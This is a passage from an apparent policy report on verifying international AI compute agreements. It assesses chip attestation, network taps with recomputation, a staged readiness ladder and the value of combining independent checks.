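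Attestation's grade drops quickly for larger claims. It has only reached stage 1 for the claim that a cluster of 100,000 chips did no training. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that current commercial systems generally can't handle large-scale training, or inference with the biggest models, whose weights need several terabytes of memory. These systems also require trust in the chip's designer and in whoever manages its keys.

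Published attacks on several commercial products already amount to a failed red-team test of attestation against an owner with physical access. The researchers didn't work under conditions fixed in advance, but that hardly matters when an attack succeeds. Attestation is still a reasonable candidate for domestic rules, where the penalties for opening up a server may deter a company. A treaty between rivals would have to put the chips in a guarded room or wait for chips that better resist physical attack.

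#### Recomputation with network taps

Recomputation would answer more questions than the other two methods, but there is less public evidence for it. Its fairly exact claim is that nearly all the data leaving a group of machines should be reproducible from the data that went in and the programs the operator declared. Cankaya isn't sure how far this is practical, because much of the traffic comes from file transfers and system management and has little to do with AI jobs. The threat model also needs work, so even stage 1 is unfinished.

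Some parts have advanced, but nobody has published a complete test of taps and recomputation working together. Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented a prototype at the May workshop that handles the small random differences between honest runs. Cankaya reports that a forthcoming paper demonstrates network traffic that is identical bit for bit when machines repeat a job. If operators could regenerate traffic this way instead of storing it all, a tap's fingerprints would be much easier to check.

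Amodo's rack of H200 chips will be the first public pilot of the combination. It could move the method through stage 2 quickly if Amodo publishes how often honest jobs fail to match and lets an independent laboratory repeat the measurement. A working pilot alone will not put the method at stage 4, because the error rates must be measured and the red-team test run before or during the pilot.

### Is the ladder too slow?

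The seven stages could take 35 months if done one after another, assuming two months to write the claim, six each for the measurements, the red team and the pilot, three for a joint exercise and twelve for provisional operation. That is several generations of AI at the shorter end of the 6-to-24-month range.

Most of the stages can overlap. If the measurements, the red team and the pilot together took ten months, provisional operation could begin after 15 months. Both governments could then see the monitors' readings, but neither could yet treat an alarm as proof of a breach. Ten months is optimistic, because Lucid Computing allows 18 months for a pilot with adversarial testing on only 16 chips. At that pace, readings would start after 23 months.

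Money probably matters more than the number of stages. According to Baker and colleagues, research on flexible hardware guarantees, one of the better-known proposals, received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, and funders expected to spend another $2 million to $10 million on hardware mechanisms after a call in 2025. As of early 2025, most of the technical problems they list were getting little or no work. The American seismic programme had spent about $450 million by 1970. Larger budgets would not shorten a year of provisional operation, but they would let several teams work on competing designs at once.

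Harack and colleagues conclude that near-term research and state policy can lower the cost of later agreements and ease the security worries that come with them. David (in Somerville) adds that having tools closer to readiness would make a treaty cheaper and more likely. Testing now therefore speeds up any later agreement, even if nobody has yet decided to negotiate one.

A crisis could come before any method has passed every stage. If governments shut down data centres in the meantime, the stages could determine the order in which the sites reopened. Small sites with inspectors living nearby and monitors that had passed a red-team test might restart first. Sites where the verifier would rely on equipment alone could wait for the joint exercise and some months of provisional operation. Each step would carry a risk, but the parties could limit the number of chips exposed to it.

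A domestic regulator that currently accepts companies' own figures can start using a monitor after stage 2 to choose which companies to audit, provided that an alarm alone carries no penalty.

### Can a method pass and still be bad?

Some bad methods will pass testing. Suppose builders submit 20 methods, four of them good, and a test passes 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. On average, 3.6 good methods and 1.6 bad ones pass, so nearly a third of the approved methods are bad. If a second test is just as accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, an average of 3.24 good methods and 0.16 bad ones pass both, and the share of bad methods drops to about 5 per cent.

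This is the main statistical reason for having several stages instead of one large test. The benefit depends on the tests being different. If a laboratory measurement and a pilot both use the builder's own list of workloads, they could miss the same flaw, and passing the second would add little evidence.

Even a long series of passed tests can't prove that a device is sound. Cankaya cites a review from nuclear arms control that found no accepted method for proving an electronic system has no vulnerabilities. After three decades of work, researchers in that field had not built mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely simple chips.

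Part of the danger is that officials may describe a pass too broadly. A certificate reading "Certified for treaty verification" would invite governments to rely on the method for things nobody tested. A safer certificate would read: "Passed stage 4 for the claim that this site ran no undeclared job larger than 10²³ operations, against an operator with unlimited access between monthly inspections. Red-team effort: six people for four months. Valid for firmware version 3 until June 2029." The certificate should expire on that date even if nothing has changed, because attackers will have had longer to study the equipment.

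Stored evidence offers some protection against a mistaken pass. In Cankaya's design, the verifier keeps fingerprints of the data, and the operator keeps the data or can regenerate it, so inspectors can recheck old records with better software. An operator who cheats would have to guess what future software might detect. The prospect of being caught later can deter cheating, although a late discovery can't undo a finished training run.

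A method can also inspire false confidence when there is no list of stages, because a minister who wants an agreement can usually find an expert to call the method ready. A published list at least lets a critic ask which stage the expert means.

### Can a combined system be ready before its parts?

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe ten methods, from satellite images to reports sent by the chips themselves, and a way to evade each. They conclude that no single method is foolproof but that a combination could be strong, and they compare imperfect checks to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in the others.

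Several weak checks can together catch most violations if they fail independently. Three checks that each catch half of all violations would together catch 87.5 per cent. A monitor with a 50 per cent detection rate would be a poor basis for a treaty on its own but could still be useful alongside other checks. False alarms also add up. If each of the three checks has a 1 per cent false alarm rate and any one alarm starts an investigation, the combined rate is almost 3 per cent.

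It is hard to establish that layers of verification are independent. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Chips and people fail for different reasons, but the proposed taps and sensors may both send data to clusters of trusted computers, so a flaw in those clusters could weaken two layers together. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. If each of 100 accomplices has a 1 per cent chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one talks is 63 per cent. With ten accomplices it is about 10 per cent, and the same small, loyal team would probably get through the interviews too.

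Extra checks on one part of the problem don't help with another. For example, adding five more instruments to the taps that Cankaya and colleagues designed would not help reveal a hidden cluster. A combined system needs at least one good check for each of the four things a verifier has to establish, and can add more checks to strengthen the weak ones.

Physical protection is probably the most valuable addition to attestation, which fails when the owner can take a chip apart in private. Aarne's proposal would make private access much harder by adding tamper-evident cameras and a record of everyone who enters. Attestation might then pass a red-team test in a guarded hall even if it fails the same test on an attacker's bench. *AViD Workshop 2026* likewise reports that attestation from trusted hardware probably isn't enough by itself when a hostile state controls the building, and that measurements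 from outside the chip would make prohibited work harder to disguise.

A system can be ready even if none of its parts would be sufficient alone, but it has to be tested as a whole. Testers would still measure each part separately, because they can't calculate a combined rate without knowing the individual ones. From stage 3 onwards, they should test the whole system together, including the guards, the cameras and the staff who read the alarms. Wasil and colleagues recommend red-teaming entire verification regimes for this purpose. The red team should look first for anything that several checks share, such as a power supply, a clock, a data link or a single official who can dismiss alarms from all of them. If one attack on a shared component disables three checks, the evaluators should count them as one.
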